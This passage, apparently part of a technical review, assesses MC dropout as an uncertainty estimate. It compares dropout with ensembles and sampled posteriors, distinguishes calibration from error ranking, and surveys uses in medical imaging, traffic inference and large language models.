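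| Single network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 83.4% | 71.0% |

The ensemble, which is not presented as a Bayesian method, came closer to the sampled posterior than the standard variational method did. The ranking changed on damaged images, where HMC, the method most faithful to the posterior, had the lowest accuracy, below even a single ordinary network. The best MCMC variant also did worse there than the cruder Langevin sampler. In this network, which had a practical architecture, a closer match to the posterior did not make a method more useful on damaged images.

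This comparison leaves out MC dropout, so measurements of how far MC dropout is from a sampled posterior still come from small networks like those of Foong and colleagues and Djupskås and colleagues. We can't assume that the table's results for independent Gaussians hold for dropout masks without testing them.

The usual explanation for why ensembles do well is that they reach several modes of the posterior. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), which compares methods on pulse signals that an optical sensor records through the skin, applies this explanation to dropout. It suggests that the thinned networks may stay near one mode because they all descend from one parent, while the members of an ensemble may cover more. But Izmailov and colleagues found that one long HMC chain captured nearly as much variety in its predictions as several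 independent chains, so a single connected region of the posterior holds networks that disagree widely. Staying in one region would then not be much of a handicap for a method that explored it well. Dropout's masks, however, can only delete parts of one trained network, and the deletions do not depend on the shape of the posterior around it.

*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) compared plain ensembles with ensembles of Bayesian neural networks, which bears on whether dropout masks add anything to an ensemble. Once the ensembles were large enough, the plain ones generally did as well or better on test data from the same source as the training data.

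MC dropout needs less training than an ensemble but more computation for each prediction. In the comparison on pulse signals, MC dropout used 50 forward passes per prediction, ten times as many as the ensemble, which required training 5 networks. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, list minimal training effort as dropout's attraction and the computation needed for sampling at prediction time as its drawback. Someone who has one trained network with dropout layers and cannot train more may choose MC dropout for that reason.

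### Ranking errors, calibration and closeness to a posterior

Weiss and Tonella define uncertainty quantification without mentioning a posterior. They study supervisors, software components that reject a network's output when it is likely to be wrong. A supervisor's score only has to rise with the probability or severity of an error. Doubling every score or taking its logarithm would preserve their ranking, so a method can meet this requirement even if its variances are wrong by a factor of ten.

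Calibration requires the stated probabilities to match the observed frequencies, but it can hold even when the uncertainties don't rank the inputs by difficulty. Suppose the errors are normal, with standard deviation 1 for half the inputs and 3 for the other half. An interval of ±4.9 for every input covers practically all the errors in the first half and 90% in the second, or 95% overall. That is the correct average coverage for a 95% interval, yet the interval has the same width for easy and hard inputs and so cannot distinguish them.

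Dropout's best recent figures are averages of this kind. In *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap*, Gibson (2025) compared MC dropout with his own method, which uses a linear approximation to imitate retraining on reweighted data. On 5,000 records of California house prices, dropout's 95% intervals covered 94.7% of the true values, and the new method's covered 89.1%. Dropout also had a better log score (−1.245 against −1.389) and took 45 seconds instead of 375. On MNIST digits, the new method did better. The correlation between its uncertainty and the network's errors was 0.387, against 0.295 for dropout, and its probabilities were better calibrated.

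Dropout's win on the house prices is credible because the author was testing his own method against it. But coverage averaged over all houses does not show whether the intervals were wider for the houses the network priced badly. The MNIST networks had accuracies of 84.4% and 82.1%, far below the 98% that ordinary networks had reached by 2012, so the MNIST half of the comparison concerns poorly trained models.

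*Metropolis-Scale Resilient and Trustworthy Traffic Flow Inference Using Multi-Source Data* (2026) estimates traffic flow on every road segment of a large city, including segments without any measurements. The paper reports that switching off MC dropout did the most damage on those unobserved segments and much less on segments with a long record. Using dropout only during training, with a single pass at prediction time, helped on the unobserved segments but less than using random masks at both stages. Ten passes of 0.03 seconds each were enough. Unlike the flat interval of 2025, this pattern of helping most where data are missing is what one would want from epistemic uncertainty. The experimenters judged the method by prediction quality and calibration, without a reference posterior, so the results are evidence that dropout is useful but don't show how close it comes to the true posterior.

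*Predicting the Kinematics of the Cold Circumgalactic Medium from its Morphology* (2026) trained a convolutional network to predict how fast the gas around galaxies moves from images of its glow. The spread of the network's predictions under dropout had no significant correlation with their errors, but rose with pixel brightness. The paper attributes the missing correlation to large aleatoric uncertainty, which dropout masks do not measure. The link with brightness looks like the effect in the formula for one hidden layer, where stronger inputs produce larger ReLU activations, so the same masks delete larger contributions. The paper does not test this explanation.

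A standard way to isolate the epistemic part of a classifier's uncertainty is to subtract the average entropy of the single passes from the entropy of the averaged class probabilities. The difference is the mutual information between the prediction and the weights. If two masks give a class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in a two-class problem, the average is 0.5 and the total entropy is 0.69 nats. Each pass has an entropy of 0.33, so the mutual information is 0.37. If both masks give 0.5, the total entropy is again 0.69, but the mutual information is zero because the two passes give the same probabilities.

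*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) tested these quantities on photographs of retinas, with a drop rate of 0.3 and 30 passes. In setting aside the cases most likely to be wrong, total entropy scored 0.249 and mutual information 0.425, where lower is better. Mutual information, which is supposed to be the epistemic part of dropout's output, was the poorer guide to errors, and the score became useful when the ambiguity that any ordinary network reports was added back. Ambiguity may cause more of the errors in this task than ignorance does. The masks also gave coarser samples than a Bayesian neural network fitted for comparison. The paper's own measure, which divides epistemic uncertainty among the classes, becomes unreliable when the sampled probabilities are very skewed. For the second most severe of the five grades of disease, it was reliable in 22% of cases with dropout, while with the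 Bayesian network it was reliable in over 60% of cases at every grade.

Filos and colleagues had earlier found, also on retinal images, that referring the most uncertain half raised accuracy much more with random masks than with a single pass. Both this result and the figures above can be true, because a total uncertainty score can rank errors well even when its epistemic part does not.

Valdenegro-Toro shows results for a network with MC dropout that was trained on handwritten digits and then given pictures of clothing. Many of the clothing pictures got high entropy, but some got very low entropy and some ordinary digits got high entropy, so no entropy threshold cleanly separates clothing from digits.

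The clearest sign that dropout's uncertainty can be useful without the variational derivation comes from medical imaging, where people now add dropout to networks that other groups trained without it. *Confidence is Not Reliability* (2026), a study of tumour segmentation, reports that Ledda and colleagues found this injected dropout competitive with dropout used from the start of training, provided the resulting uncertainty is rescaled. Training did not fit q to the posterior in these networks, so nothing ties the distribution to a posterior. The injected masks still measure how fragile a prediction is when parts of the network are removed. That fragility seems to accompany error often enough to be useful, and a scale fitted to data corrects the size of the uncertainty.

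### Large models and language models

Repeated passes take more computation as networks grow. Özdemir, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Parallelism for Fast and Efficient Bayesian Learning*, say this has mostly confined sampling-based methods to small demonstration models. They divide the random samples among processors, and in their experiments this scaled almost perfectly when the number of samples grew along with the number of processors. They present MC dropout as one of the methods that can benefit, and say the standard deviation over its masks captures epistemic uncertainty, but they don't mention that the drop rate influences it.

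A language model generates an answer as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), drawing each at random from a distribution that depends on the tokens before it. The same question can therefore get different answers even when the weights are fixed. MC dropout also varies the weights, and on the variational reading one mask would have to stay in place for the whole answer, as it must for a whole sequence in a recurrent network.

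Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, describe the same split of total entropy into an aleatoric part and an epistemic part, the mutual information. They note that estimating the epistemic part requires a distribution over the weights, but large language models have far too many weights for the usual approximations, and outsiders often cannot access them. They add that several groups now doubt whether the classical distinction suits language models.

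In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 methods for estimating uncertainty on five language models, including DeepSeek-V3 and models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families. The tasks covered general knowledge, school mathematics and programming. Deg and EigV did best overall, though the ranking changed with the task and with whether the model wrote out its reasoning first. Both methods sample several answers and score how far they agree, which requires no access to the model's weights. The paper's survey lists MC dropout among the methods that require the weights, full training and a large amount of computation.

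For a time, machine translation researchers sampled dropout masks to judge the quality of a translation. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes later work in that field in which other estimators compared favourably with both MC dropout and deep ensembles and ran considerably faster.

Bayesian methods for language models now cover only a small part of the network. Low-rank adaptation adds small matrices to a trained model and fine-tunes only these, so learning a distribution over them is practical. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) does this for Llama-2-7B, which has seven billion weights, with four samples per prediction. Averaged over six tests of commonsense reasoning, it was the most accurate of the methods compared. Only one other method had a lower calibration error, by a small margin, and it was clearly less accurate. As with dropout in only the last few layers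 of an image network, the other weights keep point estimates. Here too, the scores measure accuracy and calibration, not the distance to the posterior of the whole model.

Methods that measure uncertainty by how much samples agree can miss errors that the samples share. Liang and colleagues give an example in which a small Qwen model's sampled answers to a mathematics question agree but are wrong. The agreement-based uncertainty score is therefore low, although the model's internal state, as they measure it, lies close to a direction associated with doubt. Dropout can fail in the same way, as in the gap experiment, when predictions from different masks of one trained network agree across a gap in the data.
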